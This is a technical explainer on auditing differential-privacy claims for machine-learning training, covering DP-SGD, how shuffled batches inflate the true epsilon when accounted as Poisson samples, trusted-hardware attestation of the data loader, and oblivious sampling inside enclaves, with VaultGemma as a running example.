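# Verifying the Subsampling Behind a Differential-Privacy Claim with Trusted-Hardware Attestation

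## The privacy claim, the random sample and the attestation report

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's record. Companies and research groups use it when they train machine-learning models on data that may contain private details. They state the strength of the protection as a number, ε (epsilon), with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. They calculate ε from a few facts about the training run, usually including that the training program picked the records for each step at random and that nobody learned which ones it picked. Some modern processors can sign a statement about the program they have loaded, and a remote party can check the signature. Such a statement might be evidence that the program picked records at random, though its value depends on much besides the signature.

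VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters whose weights Google released in 2025, is a typical case. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state ε ≤ 2.0, with a second parameter δ (delta) of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for every sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training data. They also publish the settings behind the figure: 100,000 training steps, a noise multiplier of about 0.614, and randomly drawn batches averaging 517,989 sequences. An auditor can repeat the calculation from settings like these without seeing the data, but cannot tell from the released weights whether the data loader drew its batches as the calculation requires. Nothing suggests that Google's loader did otherwise, but an outsider has to take the company's word for it.

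Companies' privacy claims are not always reliable. Apple has said since 2016 that differential privacy protects the usage data it collects from customers' devices. In *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the closed-source code that ships with macOS, ran its privacy mechanisms and compared their outputs with the advertised guarantees. Five of the nine mechanisms failed, affecting 87% of data collection in macOS Sonoma and 68% in its successor, Sequoia. Every mechanism that relied on floating-point noise used a noise generator with known weaknesses. The auditors also found that one component of a protocol for aggregating users' reports was configured with local differential privacy switched off. This exposed individual records, before aggregation, to anyone with access to the logs.

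This audit concerned data collection rather than model training, and it was possible only because Apple's code runs on machines that other people own. A training run happens in the company's own data centre, where outsiders can't obtain the code to examine it. The company may also be more tempted to weaken the privacy protection in training, because noise makes a model worse. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a trainer could do this while still claiming compliance: clip less, add less noise, use predictable randomness, draw larger batches than it declares, or protect only some of the steps.

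Statistical tests can catch some of this from the outside. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) simulated three implementation errors modelled on documented failures, including a mismatch in the sampling rate. The claimed ε was 8, but the errors raised the true privacy loss to between 12.12 and 21.98. The paper's own test detected all three errors, while one older test detected two and another detected none. These tests produce a lower bound on the privacy loss, so they can refute a claim when the bound exceeds the claimed ε, but they can't confirm one. An auditor who wants positive evidence has to look at how the training ran.

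### What ε promises

The formal definition compares two datasets that differ in one record, which the literature calls neighbours. Write M for the randomised training procedure, D and D′ for the two datasets, and S for any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 2, including one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from the small allowance δ. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure". In practice, δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

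An auditor needs to know what the trainer means by neighbouring datasets that "differ in one record". The difference may be a record added or removed, or one record replaced with another. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that a guarantee of ε for additions and removals becomes one of 2ε for replacements, with a larger δ, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. Two honest trainers can therefore quote values of ε that differ by a factor of two for the same protection.

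### One step of private training

Most private training of neural networks uses DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps. The standard form comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. At each step the program draws a batch B of records, and for each record x in it computes the gradient g(x), the direction in which the model's error on x grows fastest. It then shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a fixed limit C:

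ḡ(x) = g(x) / max(1, ‖g(x)‖ / C)

This is clipping. It ensures that no record can move the sum of the gradients by more than C, however unusual the record is. Next the program adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size L:

g̃ = (1/L) · (Σ ḡ(x) + z)

Finally it moves the parameters θ a small distance against the noisy gradient, with η as the learning rate:

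θ_new = θ − η · g̃

The noise multiplier σ sets the noise in proportion to the most that one record could contribute. Each step leaks a little information, and a calculation called a privacy accountant adds up the leakage over all the steps and gives ε and δ. The resulting ε depends heavily on the calculation used. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, while an older theorem gives 9.34. Both calculations rely on the random choice of batches to get a lower ε.

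### Drawing the batch

The program can make that choice in three common ways. Under Poisson sampling, it includes each record independently with a fixed probability q, so batch sizes vary. Under sampling without replacement, it draws a fixed number of distinct records uniformly at random from the full dataset for each batch. Under shuffling, it permutes the whole dataset once per pass and cuts the result into consecutive batches, so each record appears exactly once per pass.

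Programmers like shuffling because it is fast and produces batches of the same size, while theorists mostly prefer Poisson sampling because independence makes the proofs easier. Both preferences date from the start, when Abadi and colleagues noted that in practice one builds batches by permuting and partitioning the data, but assumed independent picks "for ease of analysis". The two methods can give considerably different values of ε.

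Random batches help because an observer of the model does not know whether a given record took part in a given step. The name for the gain is privacy amplification by subsampling. If a mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy with respect to the records it receives, and it receives a Poisson sample with probability q, then with respect to the full dataset it satisfies ε′, where

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

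Let P be the probability of some outcome when Alice's record is in the dataset, and P′ the probability when it is not. With probability 1 − q, the batch leaves Alice out, and the outcome is as likely as if her record were not in the dataset. With probability q, the batch includes her, and the mechanism's guarantee limits the outcome's probability to at most e^ε · P′. Therefore P ≤ (1 − q)P′ + q · e^ε · P′ = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P′. A similar argument bounds P′ in terms of P. The privacy parameter with subsampling is therefore ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which is close to qε for small ε.

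If ε = 1 and q = 0.01, then q(e^ε − 1) is about 0.01718 and ε′ is about 0.017, nearly sixty times smaller than ε. Steinke describes a mechanism that reaches the bound exactly, and *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) likewise finds the formula to be a fundamental feature of subsampling. The bound therefore gives a trainer no margin of safety.

One condition the derivation depends on, which a quick check could easily miss, is that the rest of the batch looks the same whether or not Alice is in it. Steinke mentions a rule that violates this condition by using the entire dataset with probability q and nothing otherwise. Every record is included with the correct probability q, but the rule yields no meaningful amplification because a single output may well reveal whether the dataset was used. An auditor who checked only the average sampling rate would approve this rule.

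The derivation also assumes that the observer doesn't know which records were drawn. For someone who knows that Alice's record was in the batch, the step has a privacy loss of up to 1, and the 0.017 figure no longer applies. Sasy and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Oblivious Sampling Algorithms for Private Data Analysis*, state the general rule that once the identities of the sampled records are revealed, the mechanism has the same ε and δ as it would without sampling.

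By a rough calculation, most of VaultGemma's stated privacy protection comes from the secrecy of the sample. Its 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so a batch of 517,989 holds about one sequence in 25,000, and an average sequence takes part in about four of the 100,000 steps. Only the noise in those four steps would protect the sequence from an observer who knew which steps they were. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the standard formula for Gaussian noise then gives an ε of roughly 25, compared with the published 2.0 at the same δ.

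### How a processor attests to a program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. In principle, neither the machine's operating system nor its administrator can read or alter what is inside. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the main commercial kinds: Intel's SGX, which protects a single application, and AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. The processor encrypts data before sending it to main memory, but an operator can still see which addresses the program reads and writes.

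A remote auditor needs more than isolation, so TEEs also offer remote attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the program it loaded. The trainer publishes the program's source code and build instructions, and the auditor uses them to compile a copy. If the build is reproducible as defined in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, anyone who uses the same source, build environment and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The auditor can then compute in advance the cryptographic hash that the hardware should report if it loaded the published program. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call this expected hash a reference value in *RFC 9334*, an architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force.

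The trainer now starts the program inside the TEE. While loading it, the hardware computes a hash of the initial contents of memory, called the measurement. The auditor sends a challenge, which is a previously unused random number. The program passes this number to the hardware, which signs a report containing the number, the measurement and the platform's firmware version. The signing key has a certificate that traces back to a secret in the individual chip and to the manufacturer, who vouches that the chip is genuine.

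The auditor mostly compares the report with expected values. Intel's *infrastructure setup* guide for TDX lists the usual checks: the signature should trace back to Intel's certificate authority, the firmware should be at an acceptable version, the measurement should match the expected one, and the data the program supplied should contain the right challenge or public key.

The challenge prevents the trainer from replaying an old report. However, a fresh report shows only that the program is running today, so it is weaker evidence about a training run that ended last month. To cover past runs, a designer can have the program create a signing key inside the TEE when it starts and put the public key in the report. At the end of training, the program uses the private key to sign a certificate containing the hash of the finished weights, the sampling rate, the number of steps and any other details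 it was designed to record. The auditor can then trace the signatures from the manufacturer to the chip, the program and finally the model.

The hardware's attestation report establishes only the first part of that chain, that a genuine processor loaded a program with a certain hash. Any statement in the certificate about random batches is output from that program, so the auditor has to read the code to know whether to trust it. A training program with a noise generator as faulty as Apple's would still pass attestation.

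Even when the published code is correct, the trainer can run it, obtain the expected hash and train with no privacy at all if the measurement leaves out a configuration file that sets the sampling rate or turns off the noise. Apple's disabled component was also a configuration failure. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits strongly emphasized in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service that the measurement has to cover any environment variable, feature flag or launch argument that affects the properties in question. Even a complete measurement describes only the state at launch, and an intruder who takes over the operating system inside the virtual machine can change files afterwards. Attestation also assumes that the hardware can resist attacks by its owner, who in this case is the party being audited.

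### Six conditions for the sample

A certificate from a TEE supports a stated ε only if six things are true of the training run.

1. The sampling rule matches the accountant. The program must draw its batches by the rule for which the accountant's calculation holds. An auditor can mostly settle this by reading the attested code, provided that the measurement also covers the sampling rate. Small departures need an analysis of their own. VaultGemma's loader uses Poisson sampling but pads small batches and truncates large ones to a fixed size, and Sinha and colleagues took both this variant and its accounting method from the same earlier paper.

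2. Nobody could predict or choose the seed. Programs derive their random choices from a short secret value, the seed, and whoever holds it can list every batch in advance. If the noise comes from the same seed, the holder can subtract the noise too. A trainer who is free to choose can also try many seeds and keep the one whose result it prefers, a practice that goes by the name of seed grinding. The probability q then no longer describes anyone's chance of being in a batch.

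3. The dataset is the declared one. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so undeclared copies weaken it. Even declared copies do: a document could enter VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, and the stated ε treats repeated sequences as separate units. By the usual rule for groups of records, seven copies of a sequence raise its ε from 2 to as much as 14, and raise δ too. The starting weights belong under this heading as well. If a model has already memorised the records during ordinary pretraining, private fine-tuning does not make it forget them.

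4. The sampled batch is the one used. A TEE may draw a perfectly random list of record numbers and then depend on storage and graphics processors under the trainer's control to fetch the records and compute the gradients. In the simplest arrangement of this kind, as Ge and colleagues point out, the TEE sees only the gradients that come back, and cannot tell whether they belong to the intended batch.

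5. The sample stays hidden from those against whom the guarantee should hold. Who they are depends on the claim. A company that already holds the data in readable form learns nothing new about it from the list of batches, so there the secrecy has to work against people who receive the model. If several hospitals send encrypted records to a shared TEE, the machine's operator is an adversary too, and Sasy and Ohrimenko warn that the pattern of memory accesses can give the sample away. The condition also rules out the most obvious form of audit. A trainer cannot prove that it sampled honestly by publishing the batches, because publication would destroy the amplification it wants to prove.

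6. The stated ε counts discarded runs. Trainers seldom train once. For the study that set VaultGemma's configuration, Sinha and colleagues ran seven trainings with different learning rates for every combination of model size and noise level, and five more of different lengths; the published ε follows from the settings of the final run. If the runs use the same people's data, their losses accumulate. By the basic composition theorem in Steinke, k runs with a pure guarantee of ε each have a joint guarantee of kε, so the best of ten runs at ε = 2 may carry a loss of up to 20. Deleting the other nine does not help, since the choice of the tenth depended on them. An attestation report covers a single launch of a single program, and Gloria Z notes that an operator can simply start a second virtual machine, of which the first has no knowledge. A trainer with ten valid reports for ten honest runs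 can still show the auditor only one.

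## Shuffled batches reported as Poisson samples

A trainer can run an attested program on the declared data, keep the seed secret, train only once, and still publish a wrong ε. This happens, without anyone cheating, when the program shuffles the data but the privacy accountant assumes Poisson sampling. The shuffle is visible in the published source code, and the hardware signs a correct hash of that code. The mistake comes later, when someone calculates ε.

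Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD, shuffled the data but calculated ε for Poisson sampling, and most later software has done the same. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) name Opacus, a PyTorch library, as a rare exception that offers Poisson sampling. Developers often avoid Poisson sampling because picking random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow, common compilers rebuild the program whenever the batch size changes, and Google's TPU chips need inputs of a fixed size. In a 2023 survey, Ponomareva and colleagues call it "common, though inaccurate" to train without Poisson sampling but report ε as if it had been used. Some systems that issue certificates for private training also shuffle.

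The TensorFlow Privacy library has a function that writes a privacy statement with two values of ε for a training run. Conference slides by Chua, Ghazi and colleagues show the statement for a run over 10,000 examples, with 64 per batch, a noise multiplier of 2.0, five passes and δ = 10⁻⁶. It gives ε as 12.595 if each example occurs once per pass and 1.199 if the batches are Poisson samples. Leaving δ aside, the smaller value means that one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 3.3. The larger value allows a factor of about 295,000, which is hardly a limit. According to a footnote in the statement, training pipelines don't usually use Poisson sampling, but the true ε of a shuffled run "should be closer to" the smaller value. Chua and colleagues showed that the true ε can instead be very close to the larger value.

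### How a shuffle gives a record away

To study batch sampling separately from the neural network, Chua and colleagues reduce DP-SGD to a mechanism they call Adaptive Batch Linear Queries. It works through the batches S₁ to S_T in order. At step t it picks a function ψ_t that turns each record into a vector of length at most 1, and releases the noisy sum

g_t = Σ ψ_t(x) + z_t

where the sum runs over the records x in S_t and z_t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The choice of ψ_t may depend on everything released so far. In DP-SGD, ψ_t(x) is the clipped gradient of x at the current parameters, with the clipping limit scaled to 1. Anyone who has all the g_t can work out the final model, so a guarantee for the mechanism also covers the model.

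Comparing samplers also requires a definition of neighbouring datasets that suits both. Adding or removing a record doesn't work for a shuffle into equal batches, because the number of records has to equal the batch size b times the number of batches T. Chua and colleagues therefore replace one record with a "ghost" whose gradient is always zero. This definition, called zero-out adjacency, gives the same ε for Poisson sampling as adding or removing a record.

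Suppose Alice's record is in the data. Her batch contains b − 1 other records, while every other batch contains b of them, so the other records' gradients contain some information about which batch she is in. The proof of amplification by subsampling requires the rest of the batch to have the same distribution whether or not Alice is in it, and shuffling violates that condition. Sampling without replacement also violates it, because adding a record to a fixed-size batch displaces another.

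Chua and colleagues quantify this with a deliberately bad dataset, in which Alice's record contributes +1 to the sum, her ghost contributes 0, and every other record contributes −1. Before noise is added, the batch containing Alice sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if her ghost has replaced her, and every other batch sums to −b. An observer who adds b to each noisy sum gets T numbers centred on zero, except for one in a random position, which is centred on 2 if Alice is present and on 1 if she isn't.

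With σ = 0.4 and 10,000 steps, the largest of the purely random values will be around 1.5. A 1 easily hides among them, but a 2 tends to stick out. The observer can therefore just check whether any value exceeds some threshold C. With Φ(v) for the probability that a standard normal variable stays below v, the chance that this happens is

P(C) = 1 − Φ((C − 2)/σ) · Φ(C/σ)^(T−1) with Alice,

Q(C) = 1 − Φ((C − 1)/σ) · Φ(C/σ)^(T−1) with the ghost.

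Differential privacy requires P(C) ≤ e^ε · Q(C) + δ, so δ must be at least P(C) − e^ε · Q(C) for every C. At ε = 4 and C = 2.18, P(C) is about 0.327 and Q(C) is about 0.0018. Then e⁴ · Q(C) is about 0.10, so δ must be at least 0.226. For the same noise, number of steps and ε, the Poisson accountant gives a δ below 0.000012.

The gap in ε is just as large. With σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, Chua and colleagues find an ε below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.994 for shuffling. Processing the data in a fixed, publicly known order gives about 10.997, so shuffling lowers ε by at most about 0.003 in this example. With more noise (σ = 1.3), ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling, which is still more than eight times as large.

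Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, so a trainer who publishes ε is promising that it holds even when gradients line up against one person like this. Real gradients will rarely do so. At very large ε, however, Poisson sampling gives weaker privacy than even a fixed order, because it may put the same record into many batches.

### Several passes, and batches of a fixed size

The 2024 calculation covers a single pass over the data. A follow-up, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), extends it to several. If the program shuffles once and repeats that order for E passes, the lower bound equals the single-pass bound with the noise divided by √E. If it reshuffles before every pass, leakage accumulates across passes. To keep that calculation manageable, the researchers record only which of many narrow intervals the largest output falls into. Discarding the other information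 cannot help the observer, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

They then trained models to predict clicks on about 46 million records from the advertising company Criteo. At equal noise, shuffled and Poisson batches gave equally good private models. When both had ε = 5, the shuffled runs needed more noise and performed worse, even though the comparison used a lower bound on their leakage, which favors them. Shuffling did slightly better only at high ε.

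*Scalable DP-SGD* also deals with the main practical objection to Poisson sampling, the varying batch size. The trainer sets a ceiling B somewhat above the average batch. When a batch comes out larger, the program drops randomly chosen records until B are left; when it comes out smaller, the program fills the gap with dummy records of zero weight. The program behaves exactly like true Poisson sampling unless some batch overflows, so the correction to the privacy claim is small:

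δ ≤ δ_Poisson + T · (1 + e^ε) · Ψ

Here Ψ is the probability that a batch exceeds B. It falls quickly as B grows, so the extra term soon becomes negligible. In this design, a distributed job generates all the batches before training starts. That suits large datasets, but it leaves a full record of the sample in storage, and an auditor would have to check who can read it.

### What attacks on shuffled training have measured

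Chua and colleagues' bounds concern an idealised mechanism. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the leakage with an attack. In their audit, a challenger secretly picks one of two datasets, one with a target record and one with a ghost record in its place, and runs the training on it. The attacker knows both datasets, sees the noisy outputs and guesses which dataset the challenger used. To do this, the attacker calculates how likely the outputs are under each dataset, averaging over all the batches that could contain the target, and bases the guess on the ratio of the two likelihoods.

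After many rounds, the auditors have upper confidence limits α on the rate of false alarms and β on the rate of misses. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy every attack must satisfy α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ, so an attack that achieves these rates proves that

ε ≥ ln((1 − α − δ)/β)

The same holds with α and β swapped, and the auditors report the larger value.

They took 101 settings, each a combination of noise, steps and passes, from two published studies, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image study stated that it shuffled and reported the Poisson ε. The language study didn't mention shuffling, but its code used PyTorch's standard data loader, which shuffles. In about two-thirds of the settings, the measured leakage was substantially above the reported ε. The worst case was a language model fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset, with a reported ε of 3.00 and a measured ε of 12.73.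 In one image setting, on CIFAR-10, the gap was only 2%.

In these tests the attacker chose every record's gradient, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues therefore also attacked actual training runs of a small image classifier on 10,000 records. The claimed ε, computed as if the batches were Poisson samples, was 1.0. The attacker controlled only the gradients of the target record and the last record in each batch. The measured ε was 3.46 with batches of 100, but 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which is too low to expose the shuffling. When the attacker controlled only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the claimed ε in every setting, although the program was still shuffling.

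An attack can only give a lower bound on ε, because someone may always find a better attack. The true ε of the shuffled program was the same whoever attacked it, yet the estimate moved from a clear violation to a clean result as the attacker lost abilities. The number of rounds also limits the estimate. An attacker who plays 1,000 rounds on each dataset without a mistake has still only demonstrated an ε of about 5.6, because the confidence limits on the error rates can't fall any lower. An auditor who sees the sampler's code can recognise a shuffle at once, without running an attack. Annamalai and colleagues doubted that such access would settle the matter, since a trainer might show one sampler and use another. Attestation can help show that the sampler the auditor saw is the one the trainer used.

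Reading the code requires some care, because two variants that Annamalai and colleagues tested look like ordinary shuffling. One shuffles the data only within blocks of 1,000 records. The other cuts the data into batches and then shuffles the batches, so neighbouring records always stay together. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the measured ε was 0.09 for a full shuffle, 0.29 for the block shuffle and 1.00 for the shuffled batches. A programmer can make the last mistake by calling two functions in the wrong order. The researchers found the wrong order in about 290 files on GitHub and the right order in some 10,800, though these programs were for ordinary training without privacy.

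### Placing each record independently

A shuffle has the advantage of using every record once per pass. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps this property and removes the leak. The program assigns each record independently to one of the T batches at random, so batch sizes vary and Alice's placement doesn't affect anyone else's. In the bad dataset above, the observer must then tell a single 1 among noisy zeros from no 1 at all, which is much harder than telling a 2 from a 1.

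Existing software needs only a small change to use balls-and-bins sampling. The program shuffles as before, but cuts the list into batches whose sizes are drawn at random from the right distribution instead of being equal. Chua and colleagues prove that this is always at least as private as shuffling. It is more private than Poisson sampling at large ε, and in their experiments its privacy was similar or better at practical settings. In a talk on the method, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) note that Poisson sampling leaves about 37% of the records unused in a single pass, whereas balls-and-bins uses them all.

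In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) generalise the idea to longer runs. Their Balanced Iteration Subsampling uses each record in exactly k of the T steps, chosen uniformly at random and independently for each record. They prove that no other scheme that treats records independently and has the same average participation gives better privacy as the noise becomes very small or very large.

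When noise is low, sampling with less randomness can protect people better. The privacy loss of a record that takes part in m steps is then roughly m/(2σ²) plus smaller terms, so the records that happen to take part most often determine the guarantee. Under Poisson sampling with VaultGemma's settings, a sequence takes part in about four steps on average, but nearly 1% of sequences take part in ten or more and almost 2% take part in none. With balanced sampling, every sequence would take part in exactly four.

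Dong and Özgür compared the schemes in more than 60 realistic configurations. The largest reduction in noise was for a run of 176 steps with three participations per record and ε = 8, where balanced sampling needs a noise multiplier of 0.506, 9.6% less than the 0.560 needed for Poisson sampling. An older accountant for balanced sampling gives 0.588 in the same case, which would have made balanced sampling look worse than Poisson sampling.

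Neither method has a simple exact formula for its ε, which is a drawback for auditors. The accountants instead use simulation, generating many random outputs and averaging how strongly each one points to the presence of the record. For balanced sampling, the direct calculation would sum over every possible choice of k steps, but Dong and Özgür found a recursion that needs only about T × k operations per output. Because a simulated estimate can be wrong by chance, their certified version adds the probability of error to δ. An auditor should check that the trainer quotes this version, because the paper also gives a slightly lower "optimistic" noise level without a formal guarantee.

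### VaultGemma seen from outside

Google avoided this mismatch when training VaultGemma. It took the sampling method from *Scalable DP-SGD*, and all seven researchers behind that paper also worked on the model. The *VaultGemma* report says the data loader draws each batch during training, without a stored list. The accountant, from Google's open-source privacy library, assumes Poisson sampling and zero-out adjacency.

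An outsider can rerun the accountant and also check on paper whether the truncation is plausible. Google trained on 2,048 chips, each handling four sequences at a time, and combined 64 rounds into one update. An update can therefore hold 524,288 sequences, about 1.2% more than the average batch, which is consistent with the stated padding of less than 2%. If this is the ceiling B, the formula above gives an extra δ of about 10⁻¹², or 1% of the stated total.

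This arithmetic does not show that the loader worked as described. Google also prompted the model with the beginnings of roughly a million training samples and detected no memorised text. That is reassuring about the model, but a shuffled run with the same noise might well have passed too. In Annamalai and colleagues' work, even an attacker who planted a gradient could not expose the shuffle without also influencing other records. An attestation report covering the loader would be direct evidence of how it sampled, but VaultGemma has no such report.

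### What the auditor has to compare

With attested code in hand, the auditor's first job is to find the lines that form the batches and see which ε they justify.

| What the attested code does | Which ε it supports |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | The Poisson accountant's |
| Poisson sampling, padded and truncated | The Poisson accountant's, with the overflow term added to δ |
| Sampling without replacement | One from an analysis of its own; the Poisson value can be too low |
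| Full shuffle, equal batches | The once-per-pass value, unless the trainer supplies a valid shuffling analysis |
| Shuffle within blocks, or of ready-made batches | The once-per-pass value |
| Balls-and-bins or balanced sampling | One from a certified simulation or another proven upper bound for that scheme |

The once-per-pass value, 12.595 in the TensorFlow example, is a safe fallback because it assumes no privacy benefit from randomness. It holds for any order that doesn't depend on the contents of the records. Researchers have proved some better bounds for shuffling, but *Scalable DP-SGD* found that in many settings they did not improve on the bound for a fixed order.

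How well a program shuffles can depend on its settings as well as its source code. TensorFlow's shuffle function keeps a buffer of records and returns a random one from it, so it produces a uniformly random order only if the buffer can hold the whole dataset. With a small buffer, the same code may hardly shuffle at all. If the buffer size is set in a configuration file that the attestation doesn't measure, the attestation report will look the same whatever the size.

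Finally, the accountant's definition of neighbouring datasets has to match the trainer's public claim. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is for zero-out adjacency. If the claim is about replacing one sequence with another, ε doubles to 4.0 and, by the conversion that Chua and colleagues use, δ grows about eightfold.

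## Oblivious sampling inside a trusted execution environment

The stated ε can fail against whoever runs the machine, even if the attested code draws its batches by the rule the accountant assumes, because the operator can see which records the program fetches from memory for each random batch. Sasy and Ohrimenko designed sampling algorithms that prevent this leak. In their setting, several data owners, such as hospitals, send encrypted records to a TEE, and a data scientist trains a model on the pooled records without seeing them. The data scientist's organisation may operate the machine.

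### What the operator can see

A TEE has little private memory. Depending on how capable the observer is, Sasy and Ohrimenko count as private only the processor's registers (a few kilobytes), its caches (32 MB) or a protected region of 128 MB. Most of the dataset therefore sits encrypted in ordinary memory, and the program reads it in piece by piece. *An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (Allen, Nori and colleagues, 2018) lists several ways to learn which addresses the program reads: attaching probes to the memory bus, watching a cache that the TEE shares with other programs, or making the operating system interrupt the program whenever it touches a new page of memory. A program's access pattern is the sequence of locations it reads and writes.

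Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that counts people by age group. It reads each encrypted record, then increments one of four encrypted counters. An observer sees which counter the program updates after each record, and so learns the size of each group and which people are in the same group, without decrypting anything.

Sampling leaks information in the same way. A straightforward program picks m random numbers between 1 and n and loads the records at those positions. The operator can identify the batch from the memory addresses, so subsampling no longer amplifies privacy against the operator.

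A slow remedy is to read all n records for every batch and keep only the chosen ones, so that the addresses are always the same. With batches of m records, one pass over the data takes n/m batches, so the program makes n²/m reads instead of n. For 60,000 records and batches of 600, that is 6 million reads instead of 60,000. Sasy and Ohrimenko mention batches of 0.01% of the data for model training, and at that size the program reads the whole dataset 10,000 times per pass.

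This full scan is a data-oblivious algorithm, meaning that its access pattern does not depend on the secrets it handles. Allen and colleagues define the property for an algorithm A, any two inputs I₁ and I₂, and any set S of access patterns:

Pr[pattern of A on I₁ ∈ S] = Pr[pattern of A on I₂ ∈ S]

They compare it to differential privacy with ε = 0, except that it must hold for any two inputs, not only for neighbouring datasets.

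### All the batches of a pass in one scan

Sasy and Ohrimenko's Algorithm 1 produces all k = n/m batches of a pass together, which spreads the work of scanning across them. It samples without replacement within each batch, but a record can appear in several batches.

The algorithm relies on an oblivious shuffle, which puts an encrypted array into random order without revealing the order. *Prochlo* (2017), which describes a Google system for collecting software statistics, explains the basic operation. The TEE reads a small group of records into private memory, decrypts them, shuffles them and writes them back encrypted with a different key. Because the ciphertexts are new, an observer can't match the output records to the input records. The TEE repeats this on different groups until the whole array is in random order.

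Algorithm 1 has five steps.

1. The program obliviously shuffles the encrypted dataset.
2. It draws a template for each batch. For batch i it picks a pseudorandom permutation ρᵢ of the numbers 1 to n, and the number j belongs to the template if ρᵢ(j) ≤ m. Each template then holds m distinct numbers. These are placeholders that determine how the batches overlap, and the scan in the next step decides which records they stand for.
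3. It scans the shuffled dataset and makes copies. It holds one current record and goes through the numbers j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each template that contains j, it writes a freshly encrypted copy of the current record, tagged with the encrypted batch number, and reads one more record from the dataset. When it has finished with j, the record it read last becomes the current one.
4. It obliviously shuffles the copies.
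5. It decrypts the batch numbers in the open and groups the copies by number.

The templates hold k × m = n numbers in total, so the scan always makes n writes, with one read for each.

Sasy and Ohrimenko work through an example with six records, A to F, and three batches of two. The first shuffle gives the order D, A, E, C, F, B, and the templates are {1, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 5}. All three templates contain 1, so the program writes D three times, reading past A and E while it does. Only the template for batch 2 contains 2, so the program writes C, which is by then the current record, to that batch. No template contains 3. For 4 and 5, the program writes F to batch 1 and B to batch 3.

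| Record read | Copy written | Batch number attached |
|---|---|---|
| D | D | 1 |
| A | D | 2 |
| E | D | 3 |
| C | C | 2 |
| F | F | 1 |
| B | B | 3 |

After the second shuffle and the grouping, the batches are {D, F}, {D, C} and {D, B}. A and E go unused in this pass, which is normal when batches are independent.

The operator sees two oblivious shuffles and, between them, a scan that reads and then writes each position in order. The scan looks the same whatever the templates are. The program encrypts every copy afresh, so the three copies of D do not look alike. The operator eventually sees the batch numbers too, but each number always occurs exactly m times, and the second shuffle puts them in random order.

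Without that second shuffle, the operator would see the batch numbers in scan order: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3. Copies of the same record always have rising batch numbers, so each drop in the sequence marks the start of a new record and reveals something about which batches overlap. The first shuffle is needed for correct sampling as well as secrecy. The scan always uses the first record it reads, so without a shuffle the first record in the dataset would always be in at least one batch.

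A reviewer of Sasy and Ohrimenko's paper asked why one couldn't shuffle the dataset obliviously and then pick batches from it in the ordinary way, but dropped the objection after they replied. With this approach, the operator in the example would see the program fetch position 1 for all three batches and would know that some record is in all of them. The shuffle would hide only which record sits at which position, whereas the accountant for independent batches assumes that the overlaps are hidden too.

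The two shuffles account for most of the memory traffic. With the Melbourne shuffle, which Sasy and Ohrimenko use, the algorithm makes on the order of c × n memory accesses and needs private memory for roughly the c-th root of n records, or about a thousand records when c = 2 and n is one million. A program that did not hide the sample would also need about n accesses per pass, so for small c the overhead is a constant factor. For further passes, the trainer runs the algorithm again with new randomness.

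This way of measuring efficiency, which Allen and colleagues describe as standard for oblivious algorithms, ignores computation inside private memory. As written, Algorithm 1 checks nearly every number against every template, which takes about n²/m checks per pass. That is 6 million checks for 60,000 records in batches of 600, and 1 trillion for 100 million records in batches of 10,000.

### Batches of secret size

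Poisson sampling is harder to hide because the batch size itself reveals information. If Alice's record is drawn, the batch is one record larger, and the privacy accounting assumes that nobody sees this. Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2026), in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*, likewise warn that revealing how many records were selected weakens the amplification. A program could pad every batch with dummy records, but a Poisson batch can in principle contain the whole dataset, so full padding would require n entries per batch. Sasy and Ohrimenko also rejected padding to a smaller maximum, because revealing that maximum would affect the privacy proofs.

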